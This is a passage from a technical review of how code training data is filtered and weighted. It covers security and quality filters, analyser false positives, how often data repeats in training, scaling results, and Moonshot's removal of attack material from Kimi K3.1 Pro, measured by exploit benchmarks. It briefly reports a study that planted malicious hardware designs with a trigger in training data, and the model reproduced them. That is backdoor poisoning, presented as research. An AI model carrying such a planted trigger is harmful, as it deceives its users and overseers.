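They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each version of the Python training problems from APPS, CodeContests and MBPP. Besides pass@1, they measured two kinds of static quality. The code smell score uses the linter Pylint and runs from 0 to 10, with higher being better:

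score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring hints + style complaints) / statements

The maintainability index runs from 0 to 100, again with higher being better:

index = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171

V grows with the number of operators and operands in the program, G is the number of independent paths through it, and L is the number of lines. The table shows the published results averaged over the four models and three benchmarks.

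| Training data | Pass@1 (%) | Code smell score | Maintainability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0 | 4.5 | 64.9 |
| Augmentation | 18.4 | 5.1 | 62.1 |
| Cleaning | 19.2 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| Refactoring | 19.6 | 4.9 | 68.0 |
| Selection | 20.0 | 5.1 | 70.6 |
| Synthesis | 23.0 | 5.2 | 61.8 |
| Synthesis, then refactoring | 22.3 | 6.1 | 62.0 |
| Cleaning, then selection | 18.8 | 4.9 | 69.7 |

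Synthesis did best on correctness and, among the single methods, on code smells, but it had the lowest maintainability index, partly because its programs were longer. Models trained on synthetic solutions wrote programs of 24.4 lines on average, compared with 19.2 for cleaning, selection and refactoring. Through the length term (L) alone, that difference lowers the index by about 2.3 points, roughly a third of the gap. It is doubtful that a slightly longer program with descriptive names is harder to maintain, and the index ignores names.

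Both static scores also include programs that don't work. Even with the best training data, more than 85% of the answers on APPS and CodeContests were wrong, averaged over the four models. A short program that solves only part of the problem can still get a high maintainability index.

Cleaning followed by selection gave a slightly lower, and therefore worse, code smell score than either method alone. Kuang and colleagues suggest that applying two filters in a row left the data so uniform that the models overused a few fixed patterns. This is the kind of damage to expect from stacking filters.

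Much of the gain from cleaning may be due to chance. The team measured how far each method shifted the data by the distance between the embeddings of the original and changed solutions. On MBPP, the shift was 0.014 for cleaning and 8.4 for synthesis. Cleaning left the data almost unchanged, yet pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, and the team did not repeat its training runs. The study also provides no evidence about security, since the team did not score it separately and contest programs seldom handle passwords, databases or network requests.

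### Which filters have been tested alone

The review by He and colleagues groups the reported links between faulty training data and faulty output into 12 families. Ten papers connect vulnerable training code with insecure output. Only one connects poorly structured training code with output that is hard to maintain. That paper measured only the output and offered uncurated public code as an explanation.

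Many of the filters in the review have never had an experiment of their own.

| Filter or change | Tested alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing files that fail to compile | yes | higher correctness in a controlled pretraining comparison |
| Removing very long files | yes | with limited compute, better results on short tasks but worse modelling of long files |
| Removing Java tests that don't belong to the method they are paired with | yes | leaving such pairs in lowered compilation and test coverage |
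| Removing empty exception handlers, which hide errors | no, one of several cleaning rules for Java tests | better coverage of boundary cases and more bugs found |
| Licence, personal-data, malware and benchmark filters in The Stack v2 | no | no separate effect on the model reported |
| Final rewriting step of SwallowCode | no, tested only on top of the previous step | higher HumanEval scores |
| DataRecipe, a redesign of fine-tuning data | partly | the whole package improved every model, but separate corrections had mixed effects that were not significant overall |

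Even the isolated results are modest. The compile check, the first step of SwallowCode, barely changed the scores there. He et al. also attribute the drop in syntax errors from 7.13% to 6.68% to syntax cleaning. But that figure comes from the Semgrep experiment, in which Improta et al. removed flagged and broken functions together, so the two effects can't be separated.

Experiments that add insecure code to training data give clearer evidence that models can learn to write it. Improta and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and others, who put varying amounts of vulnerable code into small fine-tuning sets and found that the share of vulnerable output grew more than proportionally. In another study in the review, researchers planted malicious hardware designs with a trigger in the training data, and the model reproduced them when the trigger appeared. These experiments don't measure how much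 of the insecure code that models write comes from the ordinary public code in their training data.

### How analyser errors become false removals

Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's flags by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 219,723 flagged functions were false positives, which is negligible in a set of 4.4 million.

A correct flag can still remove a useful function. One description in the test set asked for a hashed column made from a vehicle's listing ID. The model trained on all the functions used MD5, and the model trained on clean functions used SHA-256. Semgrep flagged the MD5 version because an attacker can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. That weakness matters for digital signatures but hardly for labelling car listings. Many existing systems still use MD5 to check files for accidental damage, and a model needs to have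 seen MD5 in training to work on them. Best-practice flags can also remove useful functions, since a function that opens a file without naming the encoding usually works.

The analyser also lacks context. A query built by joining strings is safe if the joined part is a constant set elsewhere in the program, but a pattern search on a single function can't detect that.

How many sound functions a detector removes depends on how rare insecure code is. He and colleagues report a manual check of the detector in CyberSecEval, a security benchmark with 189 rules. The detector found 79% of the insecure code that its rules cover, and 96% of its flags were correct. The second figure can't be assumed for another collection. Suppose 1% of a million functions are insecure, and a detector finds 79% of those but also flags 1% of the sound ones:

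- insecure functions removed: 7,900
- insecure functions left in: 2,100
- sound functions removed: 9,900

More than half of the removed functions would be sound, even though the detector wrongly flags only one sound function in a hundred. In the hand check, a much smaller share of the functions Semgrep flagged were sound, probably because its patterns are narrow. Narrow patterns also miss more flawed functions, but the check did not measure how many because it left out the functions Semgrep had passed.

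The damage grows if the filter discards whole files. If 5% of functions are flagged and the flags are spread evenly, 64% of files with 20 functions contain at least one flag. A filter based only on the security flags would remove about 18% of these files. Real flags cluster, so the true shares would be lower, but long files from mature projects would still be removed most often.

The effects of filtering also depend on the tool. Improta and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Pylint found at least one issue in 39% to 97% of Python functions across three datasets, mostly bad indentation and long lines. Semgrep has more rules for Python than for any other language, so applying the same policy to every language would clean Python thoroughly and leave other languages largely unchecked.

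Some vulnerability labels come from project histories instead of analysers. If a commit fixes a known vulnerability, the earlier version of the code is labelled vulnerable. But programmers often tidy other functions in the same commit, and the earlier versions of those functions get the label too. He and colleagues cite an audit that found 19,944 files in a training corpus whose later versions fix known vulnerabilities. Most lines in such a file are probably fine, and the fix may have changed only one line, so replacing the file with its later version would lose much less useful code than deleting it.

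Removing only the most serious findings would also reduce the loss. In the Semgrep experiment, 18% of the issues were rated as errors, 80% as warnings and the rest as information.

### Training a model to recognise vulnerable code

Security filtering could also remove examples that a model needs for code review. A model that reviews code has to notice the concatenated query at the start of this section and replace it with the safe one. If a filter has deleted every example of the unsafe version, the model has seen only the safe version and no commits in which a programmer corrects the fault.

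Filtering out vulnerable code may do only limited harm to a model's ability to recognize vulnerabilities. Filters miss many cases, so some vulnerable code stays in the training data, and textbooks, security advisories and forum answers describe common vulnerabilities in prose. A model trained mostly on safe code might also assign low probability to unsafe code, which could help to detect it, though it would assign low probability to any rare code.

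The fine-tuning experiments can't settle the question. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, presumably including a great deal of vulnerable code, before Improta and colleagues fine-tuned it. Both that study and the one by Kuang and colleagues tested only how well the models write new code. A proper test would train two models from scratch, one with the flagged code and one without, and compare how well they write code, find known vulnerabilities and repair them, because removing the flagged code could improve the first ability and weaken the other two.

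A developer can instead keep vulnerable code and label it. SVEN, a method from He and colleagues, learns a short sequence of numbers that is added before the prompt to steer a model towards secure code. Training it on about 1,600 hand-checked examples based on security fixes gave better security and correctness than training it on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. The insecure code is useful because the method learns from how it differs from the fixed version. This was a small fine-tuning experiment, but it suggests that a few well-labelled pairs of vulnerable and repaired code are more useful than a large, noisy collection.

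### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The filters described so far are meant to make a model more useful. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI left cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less capable at hacking, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, and the developer can't recall it.

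Moonshot tested the models on exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released version of K3.1 Pro, with the cuts, failed on 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the version without them. It still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

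The timing of the removal may explain why so much ability survived. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training after pretraining. Removing material at that stage doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. Exploiting a flaw also takes ordinary skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and correcting failed attempts, and K3.1 Pro improved greatly at those. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring how the cuts affected ordinary programming ability would require running the same test on a version trained without them.

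A misuse filter of this kind looks for different files from a security filter. A well-written program that breaks into a server may have no vulnerabilities of its own, so Semgrep would pass it, while a carelessly written login page is full of vulnerabilities but contains nothing about how to attack anyone. Using one filter in place of the other would leave in the data most of what the other was meant to remove.

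A quality filter fails if the model gets worse at a task, while Moonshot's filter was meant to lower the exploit score. The useful material most at risk of removal is defensive: scanners that probe a company's own systems, tests that reproduce an attack to prove that a fix works, and write-ups of flaws that developers have already repaired. These closely resemble attack material because they contain working attacks. Moonshot's test measures exploitation, so it doesn't show whether the released model also became worse at finding and repairing flaws.

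## How hard to filter: compute, model size and sampling weights

A developer can set most learned filters to keep 80% of the files or 8%. Which setting produces the better model depends largely on the token budget, because a training run has to repeat data if its budget exceeds the number of tokens left after filtering.

### Quality against repetition

For a single dataset, the arithmetic is simple:

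passes over the data = token budget ÷ tokens kept

Suppose a developer has 4 trillion tokens of training to spend on code. A loose filter that keeps 4 trillion tokens allows one pass, and a strict filter that keeps 0.4 trillion allows ten. The strict filter raises the average quality of what the model trains on, but nine tenths of the run then goes over files the model has already processed. Published datasets differ enormously on this scale:

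| Dataset | Tokens | Passes in a run of 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3, training set | 4.9 trillion | 0.8 |
| *Seed-Coder*, GitHub code | about 1 trillion | 4 |
| Tu and colleagues, after their learned score | about 400 billion | 10 |
| Stack-Edu | about 125 billion | 32 |
| SwallowCode | 16.1 billion | 248 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a dataset are as good as training on new text, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026). Later passes add less and less, and performance eventually stops improving. *Repetition Mismatch* also cites Xue and others, who found that larger models overfit more easily when a small dataset repeats too often. By the four-pass standard, the Seed team's ratio of about four to one loses little to repetition, while a run on Stack-Edu alone would waste most of its compute.

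A model can train on scarce data for more passes when that data is part of a larger mix. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, based on more than 2,000 training runs, finds that 15 to 20 passes over a scarce source are useful, depending on the source's size, the training budget and the model. The generic text in the mix helps to prevent overfitting. Fifteen passes over Stack-Edu would supply about 1.9 trillion tokens, so a strictly filtered set can make up a large part of a long run if broader data makes up the rest.

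### The best threshold moves with the budget

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how filtering affects models that match images with captions. They used a popular filter to keep the best 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs. At a budget of 128 million training samples, or ten passes over the filtered pairs, filtering raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, the model trained on the unfiltered pairs was better.

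The team then worked out the best threshold for each budget. On ImageNet, keeping the top 10% was best below 100 million samples, the top 20% between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% above that. Their explanation starts from a standard formula for the error after n samples,

error = a × n^b + d,

where a and d are constants and b is negative. A more negative b means that the data teaches more per sample. The best tenth of the pairs had b = −0.18, and the band between the top 30% and the top 40% had b = −0.10. They assumed that b fades each time the model repeats a sample:

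b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the half-life in passes. With a half-life of four, for example, the best tenth has b = −0.09 on its fifth pass, so it is worth less than the poorer band was when it was new. In their measurements, the best band did fall behind new data from poorer bands after about four passes.

This reasoning applies to code, but with different numbers. An image-text model learns by comparing each caption with many images, so a repeated pair still brings new comparisons. Such models often train for 30 to 40 passes over the data, while language models rarely exceed three or four. The crossover for code may therefore come after fewer passes. Code also repeats within a single pass because duplicate removal always leaves some copies.

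### Pruning long Python files

*Brevity is the soul of wit* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in code when fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Python from The Stack. The longest 2% of the files held 20% of the tokens. The very longest files had about 500,000 tokens each and included a list of names and phone numbers and a hangman game that repeated the same if-statement thousands of times.

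The team removed the longest files until 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens were gone. They repeated every experiment on three random halves of the data to see how much the results varied, which few studies of filters do. The comparison between the 50% cut and no cut came out differently at each length of training:

- After one pass over its own data, the model with the 50% cut matched the model without it, although it had trained on half as many tokens.
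- After about 10 billion tokens each, it was 3.5 points ahead on HumanEval (about six tasks) and 1.5 points ahead on MBPP. It had made two passes and the other model one.
- After about 21 billion tokens, and four passes against two, the lead had gone.

The longest file left after the 50% cut had only about 3,600 tokens, perhaps 350 lines. With that cut, the model generally predicted long held-out files worse, and from about halfway through training it overfitted on files of every length. HumanEval and MBPP test short functions, so they could not reveal the worse predictions on long files. Llama 2 could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so long files were less useful to it than they are to a current model. By contrast, the Seed team added very long files in the last stage of pretraining.

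Hand-written rules against data tables and generated code would remove some of the worst long files. A length cutoff applied afterward would catch less junk, and a larger share of the files it removed would be good code, such as the main module of a mature project.

Singh and colleagues also cast doubt on the embedding experiments by Yang and colleagues. Each pruning method in those experiments removed 20% of the files, but SSL Prototypes removed 4.1% of the tokens and the winning combination removed 24.6%. Short files sit close together in the embedding space that both teams used, and long ones are spread out, so pruning files far from a cluster's centre partly means pruning long files.

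### Large models can learn from poor data

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* considers the extreme case, asking which data gives the best model if compute doesn't matter. The three Stanford researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from an unfiltered web crawl and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, making many passes over each dataset.

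Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw text than on four of them. The team measured loss on three cleaner text collections, so training on the poor data had improved the larger models' prediction of good text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the raw text still gave better results after the team increased that filter's dataset to 100 million tokens.

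They then added web documents with the words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better on most of these mixtures than on the normal documents alone, even when shuffled documents outnumbered normal ones. This is probably because shuffling a document still keeps related words, such as "France" and "Paris", together.

The compute needed is far beyond current runs. A 1-billion-parameter model needed one pass before the raw text won on the 670-million-token sample, about three passes on 2 billion tokens and about ten on 10 billion. For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the team projects a crossover near 10^30 arithmetic operations. Pretraining takes roughly

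operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Marin, an open project to train language models, is training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The model is expected to train on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Counting only the active parameters, that is about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which is too few by a factor of 400,000.

The projection is for web text, and the study included no test of programming. The amount of raw code is much smaller than the amount of raw web text, so the crossover for code could come at a lower budget. On the other hand, the Stanford team expects one kind of bad data to harm a model of any size: text that looks normal but gives the wrong answer. It offers a simple theory of when a filter helps. Suppose a share p of the training examples that resemble a question give the right answer, and a filter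 keeps a share R of those and a share W of the wrong ones. The probability that the model answers correctly then changes from p to

pR / (pR + (1 − p)W).

The filter helps only if W is smaller than R. With p = 0.9, R = 0.8 and W = 0.5, the probability rises from 90% to 93.5%. With p = 0.99, it rises only from 99% to 99.4%. A very strict filter can discard nearly all relevant right answers, so that R falls below W and the model gets worse.

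The team checked a few subjects in the web crawl and found that supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one. No comparable count exists for code, which may well contain more wrong answers. A function that doesn't do what its comment describes, like the temperature function in *Seed-Coder*, is the harmful kind. Minified scripts and data tables are closer to the harmless junk, because a large model can recognise them as junk and they mainly waste compute.

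The study tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and did not fine-tune them afterward. The team cautions that mixture-of-experts models, such as Marin's, may be more sensitive to poor data.

### Quality filtering at a fixed budget

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, seems to suggest the opposite. Sachdeva and colleagues compared 22 ways of choosing data from C4, a cleaned web corpus of 184 billion tokens. They trained models of 60 million and 800 million parameters for 524 billion tokens each, regardless of how much data a method kept, so a model made about 28 passes over a 10% subset but fewer than three over the full corpus.

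The quality method, Ask-LLM, shows each text to a language model, asks whether it is informative enough for training, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The coverage method, Density, favours texts with few similar neighbours in embedding space. The table gives each result as an effective model size, the size of model that would do equally well when trained on the full corpus.

| Data for the 800-million-parameter model | Tokens kept | Effective size |
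|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 184 billion | 800 million |
| Random 10% | 18 billion | 713 million |
| Density | 18 billion | 802 million |
| Classifier trained on good examples | 18 billion | 797 million |
| Low perplexity | 18 billion | 301 million |
| Ask-LLM, with a 7-billion-parameter rater | 18 billion | 1.5 billion |

Coverage sampling matched the performance of training on the full corpus, and the best quality scores did much better. The choice of score mattered much more when keeping 10% of the data than when keeping 60% or more, where most methods performed about equally. Scoring took a lot of compute. In one example, it used 10 accelerator-hours to save about 10.6 of the 24 that training needed, so filtering is worthwhile mainly if the developer reuses the scores for several runs.

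The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Stanford team's 1-billion-parameter model needed ten passes over 10 billion raw tokens, and the number of passes grew with the size of the pool. At that rate, a pool of 184 billion tokens would require well over 1.8 trillion tokens of training, more than three times the budget Sachdeva and colleagues used. A strict filter should therefore work better at their budget. Neither study shows what happens with code. C4 leaves out most code because its cleaning rules delete any page that contains curly brackets, as Singh and colleagues point out.

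Other work on the question is also split. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating strictly filtered data could beat training on looser data, and argues that filtering will stay important as models grow. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists a test comparing many passes over high-quality data with few passes over low-quality data, and gives the conclusion "There's no data like more data."

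### Evidence from code models of different sizes

Published gains from filtering code do tend to shrink as models get larger. These are HumanEval scores, in percent, from experiments that compared a learned filter with the same developers' less filtered data:

| Model | Filter | Less filtered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, phi-1 experiments | educational value | 12.2 | 17.7 |
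| 1.7 billion, *SmolLM2* | Stack-Edu | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| 3 billion, *daVinci-LLM* | model-based score on top of rules | 54.4 | 54.7 |
| 8 billion, SwallowCode experiments | Stack-Edu | 36.9 | 37.0 |

The small model phi-1 gained a lot from filtered data, even though it went through that data more than twelve times in training.

The trend in the table is weak evidence about model size, though, because nearly everything else differs too. The 8-billion-parameter model was Llama 3.1, which had already finished pretraining, and the *daVinci-LLM* filter was applied only to the data left after rule-based filtering. Fine-tuning may follow the opposite pattern. When Guha and colleagues trained on checked answers, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at code and the 32-billion-parameter model got better. A proper test would apply one filter to one code collection and train models of several sizes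 from scratch, each at several training budgets.

### Why short experiments favour strict filters

Most developers choose a filtering threshold by training on a few billion tokens. Tu and colleagues used 10 billion for each candidate dataset, far too few to repeat any data in a large dataset. Such a test measures the gain in quality from a strict filter, but not the harm from repeating data in the full run.

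Small training runs can overestimate how much scarce data to include in a mix. Zhou and colleagues mixed a scarce source, either about 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles or a similar amount of medical abstracts, with plentiful web text, and looked for the share of scarce text that gave the lowest loss on held-out text of the same kind. That share fell as the number of training tokens grew. With the Wikipedia articles and a 1.17-billion-parameter model, a test with a sixteenth of the final tokens gave a share 85 percentage points too high.

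The remedy is to shrink the data in proportion to the run. With a training budget of T tokens, a share h of which comes from a scarce source of n tokens, the model makes T × h ÷ n passes over that source. Dividing both T and n by the same factor leaves the number of passes unchanged. This correction reduced the error of the same small test to 10 points, but for a 30-million-parameter model it raised the error from 25 points to 55.

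If a developer has 2 billion tokens of good Verilog and gives it 1% of a 4-trillion-token run, the model will go through the Verilog 20 times. A 10-billion-token test run with the same 1% share uses 100 million tokens of Verilog, a twentieth of one pass, so it can't detect overfitting. Because the test run is 400 times shorter, the developer should cut the Verilog to 5 million tokens for the test, which restores the 20 passes, and cut the other sources by the same factor.

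### Sampling weights instead of deletion

A quality threshold gives every file above it the same number of training passes and drops the rest. A developer can instead vary the number of passes with each file's quality. Fang and colleagues found that changing how often individual documents appear produced better datasets for a given token budget.

In an invented example, a developer has four bands of code, A to D, with 1 trillion tokens each. The first pass over A is worth 10 units, over B 7, over C 4 and over D 2, and each repeat of a band is worth 80% of the previous pass over it. The best plan is to train next on whichever band's next pass is worth most.

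| Token budget | Passes over A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 trillion | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 trillion | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 trillion | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 trillion | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

At 8 trillion tokens, this plan is worth 50.7 units. The best simple cutoff, four passes each over A and B, is worth 50.2, and eight passes over A alone is worth 41.6. In this example, weighting is only slightly better than a well-placed cutoff but much better than a badly placed one. Weights are therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know where the cutoff should go.

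Marin chose its weights by experiment. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes the project's pipeline, Datakit, which gathers 152 open datasets, including The Stack v3, with 25.25 trillion tokens in total. Datakit removes duplicates (2.13 trillion tokens) and passages that match benchmark answers (13.66 billion). It then sets the mixture in four steps:

1. An embedding model sorts every document into one of 40 topics.
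2. A quality scorer places it in one of five bands. The boundaries differ for code, prose and mathematics, so code competes only with other code. Topics and bands together make 200 buckets.
3. The team trains just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and tests them on benchmarks.
4. A regression, a formula fitted to those results, predicts the benchmark score of any mixture and guides the choice of final weights.

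A bucket's weight determines how often the model goes through it:

passes over a bucket = weight × token budget ÷ tokens in the bucket

In an 18-trillion-token run, a bucket of 90 billion tokens with a weight of 2% gets four passes. Each document in a bucket of 360 billion tokens with a weight of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of appearing. About 23 trillion tokens remained after cleaning, more than the 18 trillion that Hall gives for the run, so every repeat of a good bucket leaves less room for other data.

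Low sampling weights preserve common kinds of material better than they preserve rare files. Sampling a million ordinary web-page scripts at 5% still keeps 50,000, but sampling at the same rate will probably drop the only public driver for some old device.

The regression is the difficult part. The formula has to allow for diminishing returns, because with a simple weighted sum the best predicted mixture would put everything into the highest-rated bucket. Modeling how each pair of buckets interacts would take another 19,900 terms, far more than 1,000 runs can estimate, so the fit must rely on simplifying assumptions. The weights are tuned to the chosen benchmarks, so the weight of a topic that no benchmark covers depends partly on chance. Small runs also have the repetition problem that Zhou and colleagues describe, unless the developer shrinks the buckets to match.

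Other developers now work in a similar way. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Poolside runs low-compute sweeps over clusters of datasets before running compute-intensive experiments on its Laguna models. Poolside also uses "high-recall" sampling of web pages, which favours coverage.

### Broad data first, selected data last

The mixture can also change during training. *Seed-Coder*, for example, saved its specially selected data for the last sixth of pretraining. A developer can therefore use a loose filter early in a run and a strict one at the end. A strictly filtered set of 125 billion tokens would repeat 32 times over a whole run of 4 trillion tokens, but only about three times if used just for the last tenth.

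Marin staged the training of its earlier 8-billion-parameter model with less planning. The team trained on a broad mixture until 3.78 trillion tokens, then added higher-quality data and started a "cooldown", a final phase in which the training steps get smaller. When more computing time became available, it returned to a broad mixture until 11.1 trillion tokens and finished with a second cooldown. Hall reports that the model matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, but there was no run without stages to compare it with. In separate experiments, Marin used the cooldown to train on scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts that had been converted to a cleaner format, and found no major improvement.

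Direct evidence that staging helps on code is also limited, because the Seed team published no run with the same data in a different order. Arctic-SnowCoder gives some support, but late training on selected code raised its HumanEval score far more than its BigCodeBench score.

A final training stage can also make a model forget some of what it learned from the broad data. The long-file experiment was in effect a late stage, because Llama 2 had already finished pretraining, and the model that then trained only on short files became worse at predicting long ones. A developer can limit this by keeping part of the broad mixture in the last stage. The developer can also save a copy of the model before that stage, compare the two versions' loss for each programming language and file length, and raise the sampling weight of any group whose loss rose.
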